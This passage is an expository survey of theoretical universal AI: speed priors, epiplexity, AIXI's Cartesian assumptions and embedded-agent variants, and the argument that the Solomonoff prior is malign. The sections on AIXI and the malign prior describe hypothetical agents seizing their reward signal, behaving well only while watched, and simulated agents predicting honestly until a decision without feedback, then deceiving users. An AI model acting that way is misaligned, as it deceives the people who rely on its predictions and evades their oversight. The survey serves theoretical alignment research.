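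The limit-computable version of AIXI approaches the ideal as computing time grows. For any universal machine, a program can keep revising its choice of action until it settles on one within ε of the best. If we stop the program early, however, we have no guarantee about the action it has reached. AIXItl has a guarantee for fixed resources but may never approach the ideal.

### The speed prior

For prediction, the most natural change is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own:

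S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

The speed prior keeps the universal prior's loss bound, with one extra term. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in n² steps. The speed prior gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n², so its total loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. After a million observations that is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for the universal prior. When the data are random, the bound applies to every distribution that a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power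 of the length of the data. In expectation, the speed prior then makes at most of the order of √(n log n) more errors than a predictor that knows the distribution.

This is nearly enough to chain loss bounds from one method to another. If a method stays within 50 bits of the speed prior, it is also within 50 bits plus a logarithmic term of any polynomial-time predictor with a short program. The comparison no longer covers slower predictors. For a program that takes 2^n steps to print n bits, the bound becomes ℓ(p) + n bits, which is more than the n bits lost by guessing each bit with a coin flip.

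The speed prior is computable, but a version of Putnam's argument shows that it cannot be computed accurately in polynomial time. If it could, a polynomial-time program could also produce a sequence that contradicts its prediction at every step. The loss bound would allow only about log n errors in n predictions on that sequence, which contradicts the predictor being wrong every time. Filan and colleagues show that their version can be computed in at most doubly exponential time, which means the number of steps is at most an exponential of an exponential of the length of the data.

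Schmidhuber's original version penalises program length twice as heavily. Computing it takes at most exponential time in general, and only polynomial time on sequences that a polynomial-time program can print. It also predicts those sequences well, but Filan and colleagues could not prove a comparable result for random data. The version with the wider guarantee is therefore harder to compute.

Longer computation approximates the speed prior more closely, but even the speed prior's exact values differ from the universal prior's. Because the speed prior is computable, Putnam's original construction yields a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. Logical inductors are also computable, so they too must lack something that the universal prior has. A penalty on running time might, however, reduce the weight of malign hypotheses, which predict well only because they contain agents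 who intend to mislead the predictor later.

### Epiplexity

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it partly because of systems such as AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level without using human games. The trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity because the rules and the training algorithm have short descriptions, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores the computation needed to get from the rules to the network. By that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which seems wrong.

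The definition starts from a random source of data X and a time limit T. Consider all programs P that can calculate probabilities and produce samples within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

ℓ(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The total description length is the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Epiplexity is the first part, the length of the best program. The second part, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. Fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes them as well as possible. A source that always produces one simple pattern has little of either.

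Pseudorandom generators show how this differs from Kolmogorov complexity. A generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure enough, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy and close to constant epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer without the seed.

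Epiplexity relates to the ideal differently than a predictor does. The sum of the two parts never increases as the time limit grows. For a single fixed string, it approaches the string's Kolmogorov complexity up to an additive constant, because with enough time one of the permitted programs can generate the string. The values still depend on the universal machine. Epiplexity also guarantees nothing about future predictions, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

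Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method measures the area under the network's training loss curve and above its final loss, and it separates structure from noise heuristically. A more rigorous but harder method adds up the differences between the predictions of a teacher network and those of a student network trained on the teacher's output. The two methods often rank datasets similarly, although the first usually gives larger values.

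The theory does not yet explain how much structure these methods find. Assuming that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data. For some natural data, the measured growth follows a power law, which is much faster.

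## AIXI as an agent outside its world

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would still have the problem of being Cartesian, meaning that it is connected to its environment only by actions and percepts. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances that interact. A robot interacts with its surroundings in other ways too. It affects them without choosing to, because its processor gives off heat, and they can affect it without going through its sensors. For example, a power surge can corrupt its memory, and a falling anvil can crush its processor.

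The series of "max" operators in Hutter's formula contains the assumption. Each one stands for an action that AIXI will choose later, and the formula assumes that AIXI will still choose by the same rule, with its whole history available. An environment program can respond to the actions in any computable way, but it cannot change the rule that produces them.

Suppose AIXI knows a password that will earn a reward of 10 in the next cycle. Before then, it can take a pill that earns 1 but erases its memory. If its leading hypothesis correctly describes how the login screen responds to each entry, the formula values taking the pill and then entering the password at 11, and refusing the pill at 10. AIXI therefore takes the pill, forgets the password and earns only 1.

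### Bridge rules

Solomonoff induction predicts a string of bits, and the laws of physics alone do not produce the right one. A program that simulated the whole universe would track every particle, but a robot receives only the readings of its own sensors. To predict these readings, the program also needs a bridge rule, which locates the agent's observations and actions in the simulated world. For a robot with a camera, a complete hypothesis would contain:

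1. the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe;
2. the position of the camera's chip and the time at which it starts recording;
3. a reading rule, such as "go through the pixels row by row and write 1 wherever the voltage is above a threshold";
4. the position of the wires that lead to the motors, and a rule for setting their voltages to match the agent's actions.

Specifying the positions need not take many bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^89 cubic millimetres, so roughly 300 bits are enough to specify any one cubic millimetre, and about 70 more are enough to specify a millisecond since the Big Bang.

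The robot's processor is part of the simulated world, so the laws of physics already determine the voltages on the motor wires. To follow the rule for actions, the hypothesis has to override those laws at one place and insert whatever action AIXI supplies.

The universal prior depends only on a program's total length, so a hypothesis can offset a more complicated bridge rule with simpler physics. In the extreme case, this saves no length overall. A program that counts through all binary strings will eventually print any given observations, but the bridge rule that locates them in the output is about as long as the observations themselves. Less extreme trades are harder to dismiss, and malign hypotheses might rely on them.

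### Bensinger's case against Solomonoff induction

The writer Rob Bensinger argued in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that AIXI's dualism comes from Solomonoff induction itself, so better approximations would not remove it. His article is a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and draws on arguments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Bensinger mainly objects that AIXI has a single "bridge axiom" when it should have many bridge hypotheses. It always equates its percepts with the output of an environment program and cannot consider any other relation. It therefore searches for the simplest program that would output its percepts. Bensinger thinks an embodied reasoner should instead search for the simplest lawful universe in which such percepts would be likely to arise.

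He expects three kinds of bad behaviour to follow. AIXI would not understand that it can die, it would seize control of its own reward signal, and it would see no point in improving the hardware that it thinks with. Most of the dialogue is about death, and Xia proposes several ways to stop AIXI from dropping an anvil on itself:

- **Training.** Programmers could punish AIXI a little whenever it approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that it would learn only about dangers the programmers recognise. It might also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button, or jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom.
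- **Self-observation.** A scanner could show AIXI the state of its own transistors. Bensinger grants that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but says it would still assume that its later actions will follow from its present memories.
- **Deleting hypotheses.** Programmers could remove every hypothesis on which rewards continue after signs of imminent death. They would then have to list in advance every camera image that might come just before it.
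- **Programs that stop.** The hypothesis class could include programs that halt when the agent dies. Bensinger answers that a halting instruction takes extra bits, and that a program without it fits the past equally well. AIXI has never died, so it has no data that favour the longer program.

### What AIXI can learn about its body

A commenter on Bensinger's companion post, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, accepts that program length decides the matter but disputes which program is shorter. The commenter argues that after enough observations, the shortest programs still consistent with them should be those that describe the world accurately, including the fact that a particular piece of hardware does the agent's thinking. AIXI would then discover, as people do, that it has a body.

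The loss bound supports part of this reply. A bridge rule of 370 bits adds at most 370 bits to the mixture's total loss, and a camera supplies that much data in a fraction of a second. But the bound does not determine what AIXI expects the anvil to do. Two deterministic hypotheses that differ only about what happens after the robot's destruction make the same predictions until then, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths, whatever AIXI has observed.

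Program length does not clearly favour immortality, however. Suppose the anvil falls in the simulation described above. The program needs no halting instruction, because it can go on applying its reading rule to the place where the chip used to be. Crushed circuits carry no voltage, so it prints zeros forever. A program that went on printing pictures of the laboratory would need additional instructions. AIXI would then expect darkness after the anvil and, if zero volts on the reward wire means zero reward, no further reward. That gives it a reason to avoid the anvil, but the reason depends on the wiring. If the engineers had used zero volts for the maximum reward, the same hypothesis would make letting the anvil fall look like the best action.

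The universal prior is also a semimeasure, so it already allows for data that end. In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Cole Wyeth notes that the probability of the data ending tends to zero over a long history, but he sees no reason why an ending could not be the most plausible prediction in some situations.

Environment programs can represent many kinds of injury too. In the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, an anonymous AIXI specialist imagines a fault after cycle 718 that gives one action the effect of another, so that the robot stretches out the wrong arm. An environment with this fault is another computable environment. AIXI's class also includes a hypothesis that covers the memory-erasing pill, in which the keyboard stops responding to AIXI's choices after the pill and types at random. This hypothesis correctly predicts that the password will not be entered.

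It is less clear whether AIXI would give such a hypothesis enough weight in time. AIXI could watch other robots take the pill, but one commenter on Bensinger's dialogue objects that seeing an identical robot destroyed is only another observation and does not interrupt AIXI's own data. Another replies that if the robots could read one another's observations and rewards, the shortest explanation of all these data might apply equally to every robot, including the one doing the reasoning. According to Wyeth, Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, because an agent that sees its own hand through its camera will form a model of its hardware. That model might not cover the part that produces and stores its actions.

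These replies seem to answer much of Bensinger's argument about death and injury, although they rely on comparisons of program length that nobody has made. His point about copies is harder to answer. AIXI is not computable, so no environment program can contain an exact copy of it. If two AIXIs share an environment, each is outside the other's hypothesis class, and the usual learning guarantees do not apply. AIXItl is computable but has a similar problem, because it needs far more time per cycle than it allows the programs it considers.

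### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair is to predict the agent's actions with the same prior as its percepts, as in the variant that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. If eₜ is the percept in cycle t, the probability of the next percept is an ordinary conditional probability under the universal prior ξ:

ξ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = ξ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / ξ(a₁e₁…aₜ)

Joint AIXI plans with these probabilities just as the original plans with its own. But a hypothesis can now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts percepts badly. Suppose hypothesis A gives each action the agent takes a probability of 0.9 and each percept it receives 0.5, while hypothesis B gives them 0.5 and 0.8, and the two start with equal weights. After ten cycles, the original AIXI favours B by about 110 to 1, because it counts only the percept probabilities. Joint AIXI favours A by about 3 to 1, because 0.9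 × 0.5 is more than 0.5 × 0.8.

Joint AIXI thus resembles evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. The original AIXI is closer to causal decision theory, which considers only what the action would cause.

This way of weighting hypotheses can prevent joint AIXI from learning the environment that copies each action, here a single bit, into the reward. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. On some of these sequences, the universal prior's probability for the repeated bit never settles at 1. If that probability is 0.9 or less at infinitely many steps, for example, the probability of getting every repeated bit right falls to zero. No program can print such a sequence, because the universal prior learns every computable one.

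The failure comes from the probability that a semimeasure loses. Solomonoff's normalization removes the loss by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum over all of them:

ξ̂(xₜ | past) = ξ(xₜ | past) / Σ ξ(x′ | past), summed over the possible symbols x′

If the correct bit has probability 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the other 0.39 is missing. Normalization divides both by 0.61, which raises the probability of the correct bit to about 98%. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalized predictions become correct in every deterministic environment in their class that never stops producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

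Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in the copying environment. The unnormalized prior gives the wrong bit far less probability than the right one. When the right bit's probability is below 1, nearly all of the remainder is the probability that no further bit will come.

A lower semicomputable function whose probabilities always add up exactly is computable, so by Putnam's argument the normalized prior cannot be lower semicomputable. The hypothesis class therefore no longer contains the mixture used for prediction. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, though they leave the question open.

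Both theorems allow arbitrary actions, including ones chosen by an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because joint AIXI plans its actions and does not draw them from its own beliefs, so the history comes from a process outside its hypothesis class. But in the copying environment, an agent that had worked out the rule would always choose 1, producing a string of ones that the universal prior easily learns. The harmful sequences may never occur. We cannot rule them out just because they are uncomputable, since joint AIXI's own policy may be uncomputable too. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions.

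Two related mixtures help locate the problem. In the first, every joint hypothesis consists of a separate agent and environment with independent weights. The actions then cancel out of the environments' weights, and the percept predictions match the original AIXI's up to a constant factor. The failure therefore requires hypotheses that link the agent to its environment, which a theory of embodied agents needs. The second mixture turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so only percepts affect the weights. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this mixture dominates both joint AIXI's predictions and the original's. A bound on either one's log loss on percepts therefore also holds for this mixture, with a fixed number of bits added.

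### Reflective oracles

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspected that joint AIXI would fail. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor instead enlarged AIXI's hypothesis class to include agents as powerful as AIXI. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle.

Each question specifies a randomized machine and a probability p. The oracle answers yes if the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For machines that might run forever, the oracle's answers divide the probability of never halting between the outputs 0 and 1, which removes the gap that damaged joint AIXI's predictions.

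The oracle avoids Putnam's diagonal argument because it is permitted to answer at random. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite yes makes the machine output 0, and a definite no makes it output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random, so the answers are consistent with the machine's behaviour.

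Reflective AIXI uses the oracle to compare the expected rewards of its actions, so it is itself a machine with access to the oracle, at the same level of computability as the environments it considers. If two such agents share an environment, each belongs to the other's hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter point out that these machines can calculate conditional probabilities directly, so it makes little difference whether we start from joint histories or from environments that respond to actions. The agent's actions also come from inside the class, so there is no longer any reason to treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

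Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI by making randomized choices that improve as it runs. For the original AIXI, comparable approximations are known only for choosing actions within ε of the best. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency.

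One serious limitation they name is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. A faster processor is useless to an agent that can already calculate everything it needs, so it is unclear how the theory would treat self-improvement. The anvil problem also remains. A larger hypothesis class lets the agent consider more environments, but the definition still assumes that nothing in them can change how the agent chooses its later actions.

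### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops part of that assumption. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and learns about both from its history. While AIXI searches a tree of future actions for the best plan, Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions and chooses only the current one, to maximize expected reward given those predictions.

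This gives the agent a way to represent damage to itself. One possible policy enters the password correctly until the agent takes the pill, and types at random afterwards. If Self-AIXI gives this policy enough weight, it will expect to lose most of the 10 points by taking the pill and will refuse it. But the theory does not guarantee that Self-AIXI learns this before it takes the pill.

Self-AIXI also relies on the assumption that an optimal policy is among those it considers, which Wyeth and Hutter say reflective oracles can ensure. A second assumption, built into its initial beliefs, is that the agent and the environment are independent, so it cannot use its own behaviour as evidence about other agents of the same design.

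*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, removes the independence assumption. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together, including any other agents. The prior favours universes with short descriptions. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing two copies of it takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to repeat them, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The prior therefore links an agent's behaviour to that of similar agents from the start. Meulemans and his co-authors prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

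The effect is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that regards the other's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting. But if it thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperation is better whenever p exceeds 5/7. Meulemans et al. defend this evidential reasoning as rational for agents that are part of the world they predict. They also consider their framework a better model of current AI agents, whose underlying models predict actions and observations in a single sequence.

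Joint AIXI makes the same kind of joint prediction, but nobody has shown that its hypothesis class contains the process that generates its history, a condition called a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to meet this condition. The agents' predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even while the agents are learning about one another.

That guarantee covers only what actually happens. An agent may still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently, which also matters for good decisions. The convergence theorem for behaviour shows only that the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs. It does not show that they reach an ordinary embedded equilibrium, in which the policies are best given how similar the agents really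 are. As with a dogmatic prior, an agent may never test a false belief about an action it avoids.

These agents still have unlimited computing power, and their histories still alternate between actions and percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped these assumptions in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the machine can overwrite those bits like any others. The model covers the anvil, the pill and every other kind of interference, but Wyeth and Hutter think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

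## The argument that the universal prior is malign

A universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including hypotheses that contain intelligent beings. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could take control of the prior's predictions and use them to influence whoever relies on them. Researchers call such hypotheses malign.

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) describes a use of Solomonoff induction that would make such an attack worthwhile. A person sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year, then sends an answer. Other people want the answer now, so they feed a sensor's data into the inductor and ask it to predict what the person will send. If a malign hypothesis controls the prediction, they receive a message that somebody else wrote, and they may act on it long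 before the year is over.

### The premises

Christiano's argument has five steps. The fullest version is by Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants want to influence other universes.
3. They can work out where someone is using a universal prior for an important decision, what data that person has, and which part of their own universe a program might read as its output.
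4. A program that simulates their universe and reads off their predictions is shorter than one that honestly describes where the data come from.
5. Such programs therefore have most of the weight once the prior has taken account of the data, and the inhabitants can make a false prediction when it matters.

The fourth step is the least intuitive, because simulating another universe seems a roundabout way to predict a sensor. Xu uses an invented programming language to show that the shortest program can be roundabout. The language works like Python, except that it ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type exec, with each letter repeated ten times, and then an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the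 new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

In Christiano's argument, the simulated universe plays the role of exec. Suppose we want to predict what someone will type. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universal prior does not penalise running time, and the larger simulations may well have shorter programs. For example, the initial state of the universe is probably simpler to describe than the state of the Earth on a given morning.

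### A bit count

The following numbers are invented, since nobody has written either program. They show how the comparison works.

| What the program must specify | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and initial state | 400 bits | 300 bits |
| Where and when to read the output | 370 bits | 150 bits |
| How to turn the readings into bits | 230 bits | 20 bits |
| That agents evolve, decide to attack and use this channel | – | 80 bits |
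| Which of the agents' many target sequences to output | – | 300 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 850 bits |

The honest program needs a complicated bridge rule, which locates the sensor and interprets its voltages. The agents in the malign program can choose a place that is easy to describe and write their predictions there in plain zeros and ones.

Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the malign hypothesis starts with an advantage of 2^150 to 1, or about 10^45 to 1. The data do not change these odds as long as both hypotheses predict them correctly. If the hypotheses then disagree about the next bit, and we ignore all others, the prior gives the honest prediction a probability of about 2^(−150).

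Some of the entries matter much more than others. If only one civilisation in a thousand would attempt an attack, the malign hypothesis needs 10 more bits and still leads by 2^140 to 1. But if the agents divide their effort equally among 2^500 target sequences instead of 2^300, their total rises to 1,050 bits and the honest hypothesis leads by 2^50 to 1. A bridge rule that was 200 bits shorter would have a similar effect. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many bits the honest hypothesis needs to locate and read the sensor, and how many the malign hypothesis needs to select the sensor's data from everything the agents would like to influence.

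### Universes that contain agents

Xu estimates how many bytes are needed to specify a universe with agents, starting from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and the 6-byte version contains closer to 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an 8 × 8 grid and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". He arrives at about 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents.

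The figure for the starting pattern is the most doubtful. Some ten-cell patterns grow forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern on an 8 × 8 grid would lead to intelligence. The upper end of the range allows for a much larger pattern. At 8,000 bits, however, the description of the universe alone would be longer than the whole honest hypothesis in the invented example.

Xu compares his range with the amount of information in the data of someone using the prior for an important decision, which he estimates at a megabyte or more. The comparison favours the malign hypothesis less than it seems to, because a megabyte of observations may follow from short laws of physics and a location, in which case the honest hypothesis does not need to list them either. Both hypotheses have to specify any truly random events in the data.

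The agents also need a motive. Xu suggests that influence over other universes would give them access to more resources. For example, they might want to influence someone's decision about which program to write next, so that the person writes one that shares the agents' values. They could still decide not to try, because simulating other civilisations takes computing power they could use for things they value in their own universe, and because agents with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence.

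Xu thinks neither consideration would deter all of them. The calculations take a roughly fixed amount of resources, while the number of universes the civilisations could influence is large. A hundred equally influential civilisations could each make an attempt with 1% probability, so each could expect a hundredth of the gains without a conflict. Opposing attempts also cancel out only if they have similar weight. If one civilisation's universe is 20 bits simpler than any rival's, its predictions have about a million times the weight.

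Everyone might also recognise the danger and avoid using universal priors, which would leave the agents nothing to influence. According to Xu, this equilibrium would break down if some civilisation had so much computing power that it started making decisions with a close approximation to a universal prior as soon as it discovered the idea.

### Finding the decision and the output channel

The machine's output does not affect the universe it is simulating, so the inhabitants cannot observe which of their cells, particles or stars a program is reading, or whether it reads a bright star as a 1 or a 0. For any program that reads a signal one way, an equally short program may read it the other way.

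This uncertainty is only a limited obstacle, because each way of reading the universe is a separate program, and the data quickly rule out the programs that read something irrelevant or reverse the bits. The agents need only ensure that a few short programs output the right sequence. Having to guess between two equally likely codes is equivalent to making their program one bit longer, and the honest hypothesis also needs bits to specify its code.

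Xu's example of a bad channel is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control its output, but the program is too long to get much weight. Agents in the Game of Life would do better to control the cells that were alive at the start, which are easier to specify. They could also use many channels at once.

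Timing is harder to arrange, because a program that reads a cell from the first step will have printed a long string of useless bits before life evolves. Xu replies that "start at a very large number" is hardly longer than "start at zero", because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, still counts late starting times as an obstacle, an objection he credits to Abram Demski. Both are partly right, since specifying an arbitrary step among the first 10^60 takes about 200 bits, whereas "step 10^60" takes very few. The agents would have to wait for one of the rare times that are easy to describe, and still control the channel then.

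A more fundamental objection is that the agents live in a computable universe, so they can neither calculate the universal prior nor simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people who use a computable substitute, and it is unclear why studying those people would tell the agents how to influence people who use the universal prior itself.

Simulating the users of a substitute also creates a self-reference problem. If the substitute includes the agents' own universe among its hypotheses, then an exact simulation of its user contains a simulation of the agents, who are simulating the user, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above. By the time the simulation reached the moment when someone reads the agents' channel, that moment would lie far in the agents' past. And if the substitute is useful in practice, it probably penalises slow programs, so a program that simulates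 a universe for billions of years would have little weight in it.

Defenders can answer that the agents do not need an exact simulation. The agents might work out which kinds of civilisation build predictors, which machines they use and which decisions they face, much as a student prepares for an examination by thinking about what examiners usually ask. This reply makes the attack conceivable, but it does not show that such reasoning could be accurate enough. To match a camera's data for years, the agents would have to predict every pixel, although they could get some of the important decisions wrong and still do well overall.

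The errors also might not stay small when each party reasons about an approximation that contains a cruder approximation of its own reasoning. Reflective oracles allow exact self-reference but guarantee only that the answers are consistent. If the agents' behaviour depends on the answers, several sets of answers may be consistent, and the agents may be unable to choose among them. This third step seems to need a formal model more than the other four do.

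### Which description is shorter

The agents can save bits by ignoring most of the data sequences in existence. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine on which the agents' own universe is especially simple, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By focusing on these cases, the agents save 20 to 30 bits on the choice of machine and another 10 on the choice of decision. Writers on the subject call this saving the anthropic update. The honest hypothesis does not get this saving, because it describes a camera without specifying that the camera's data go into a universal prior.

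In the invented count, the malign hypothesis would keep most of its 150-bit lead even without a saving of 30 to 40 bits. Xu's guesses therefore determine which hypothesis has the shorter description only if the two descriptions are otherwise nearly equal in length.

An honest program might also save these bits directly, without agents, by searching possible worlds for data that someone is feeding into a universal prior to make an important decision. However, its code would have to define "universal prior" and "important decision", whereas agents who evolve can work out both for themselves. Neither side has rigorously estimated how many bits each approach needs.

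The computer engineer Wei Dai made a different comparison, which Wyeth quotes. A planet called Predictoria uses the universal prior, while a civilisation called Adversaria has spread through a universe with the same laws of physics but a different initial state. Adversaria builds a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The description lengths are:

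Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's initial state) + K(location of the planet)

A replica: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's initial state) + K(location of the replica)

The terms for the laws cancel. If the remaining terms are about equal, each replica has as much weight as the original, so a trillion replicas outweigh it by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits. Adversaria can also end a replica soon after interfering with it and reuse the resources for a new one, so Adversaria's advantage need not shrink as the real Predictoria accumulates data.

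Wyeth replies that a complete malign hypothesis must also specify when Adversaria will interfere. Only about two million strings are 20 bits or shorter, so describing almost any moment in a long history takes more than 20 bits, and a hypothesis that predicts interference at that moment is penalized by that amount. Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a replica of this kind. But the penalty grows very slowly, and it may be small at the moments that matter most, because pivotal events are often easy to describe.

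Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument entirely. He thought that if the universal prior gave simulations significant weight, its users should too, and there would be no attack to worry about. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, especially with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that a physical predictor is processing its data, so it allows equally for data from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust. We know that our data reach a decision-maker. The honest hypothesis needs extra bits to encode this information, but the malign hypothesis does not, because the agents in it care only about decision-makers.

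The argument then depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than the fact that the data reach an intelligent agent. Wyeth finds this unclear. He sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he lists many conditions it must meet. Adversaria must be simple, evolve life fairly early and have enough computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators that they can barely reason about. He compares the argument to telling a mind–body dualist that it is so surprising to be a conscious being and not a rock that a conscious creator must have arranged it.

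### What the loss bound allows

John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions also uses Solomonoff induction, objected to the argument in a review of Xu's article. In any computable world, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program. Agents who mislead the predictor make errors and lose weight, so in the long run they cannot influence it. With enough data before the first important question, the problem should disappear, although nobody can calculate how much data is enough.

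Wentworth notes that the guarantee does not apply if the world depends on the inductor's predictions, because the world then contains something uncomputable. Wentworth concludes that malign hypotheses are a symptom of the known difficulties with predictors that are part of the world they predict, and that solving those difficulties would probably remove the malign hypotheses too.

Christiano answered that the agents can behave perfectly until a decision on which the user gets no feedback in time. This is compatible with the loss bound, as the invented count shows. If the honest hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, the prior's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, so the prior gives the actual bit a probability below 1/2 on fewer than 1,000 occasions, however many malign hypotheses there are. That is an excellent record over a billion observations, but the bound allows one of those failures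 to fall on the day when the people outside the sealed room read the predicted answer and act on it.

More data does not necessarily help either, because it eliminates only the agents who have already deviated or made a mistake. Agents who have predicted a billion bits correctly have lost no weight relative to the honest hypothesis.

Xu points out that a program can predict honestly and then turn malign without its text specifying when to switch, so the switch need not make it longer than a program that stays honest. The program contains a universe's laws and initial state, and the universe's inhabitants decide when to deviate from honest prediction. Their plan to do so has to be a likely enough result of the simulation.

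Wentworth agreed that feedback was the better framing, and added that the user needs some way of knowing which decision is right. If agents can recognise a class of decisions for which nobody can supply correct answers, no training data will remove their influence over that class. Some other uses are much less exposed to this influence. One commenter suggested testing a random number generator on 64-bit strings, which an agent in another universe would have no obvious reason or means to influence.

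### Whether the fault lies in Solomonoff's prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. He imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity can fight or give in. For each option, people ask the Oracle whether humanity's president will approve of the decision ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, fighting is the better choice.

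But the Oracle then considers that such a moment occurs only once in reality, while other civilisations may have simulated it millions of times. It infers that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. They would want Oracles to recommend giving in, so they would show the simulated Oracle an approving president if humanity gave in and a disapproving one if it fought. The Oracle believes it is probably in a simulation, so it predicts that the president will approve if humanity gives in. Humanity follows the advice and loses the territory.

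Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. The first is that the Oracle thinks it may be alone in a simulation that takes little compute, but the farmers in the lost territory have no reason to believe this about themselves. The second, more important mistake is that people asked the Oracle for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 identical Oracles are in simulations where a decision affects one person, and the remaining one is in a real world where it affects a million. The probability of being in a simulation is 99.9%, but about 99.9% of the people affected are in the real world. A decision-maker who cares equally about everyone should therefore act almost as if the simulations did not exist.

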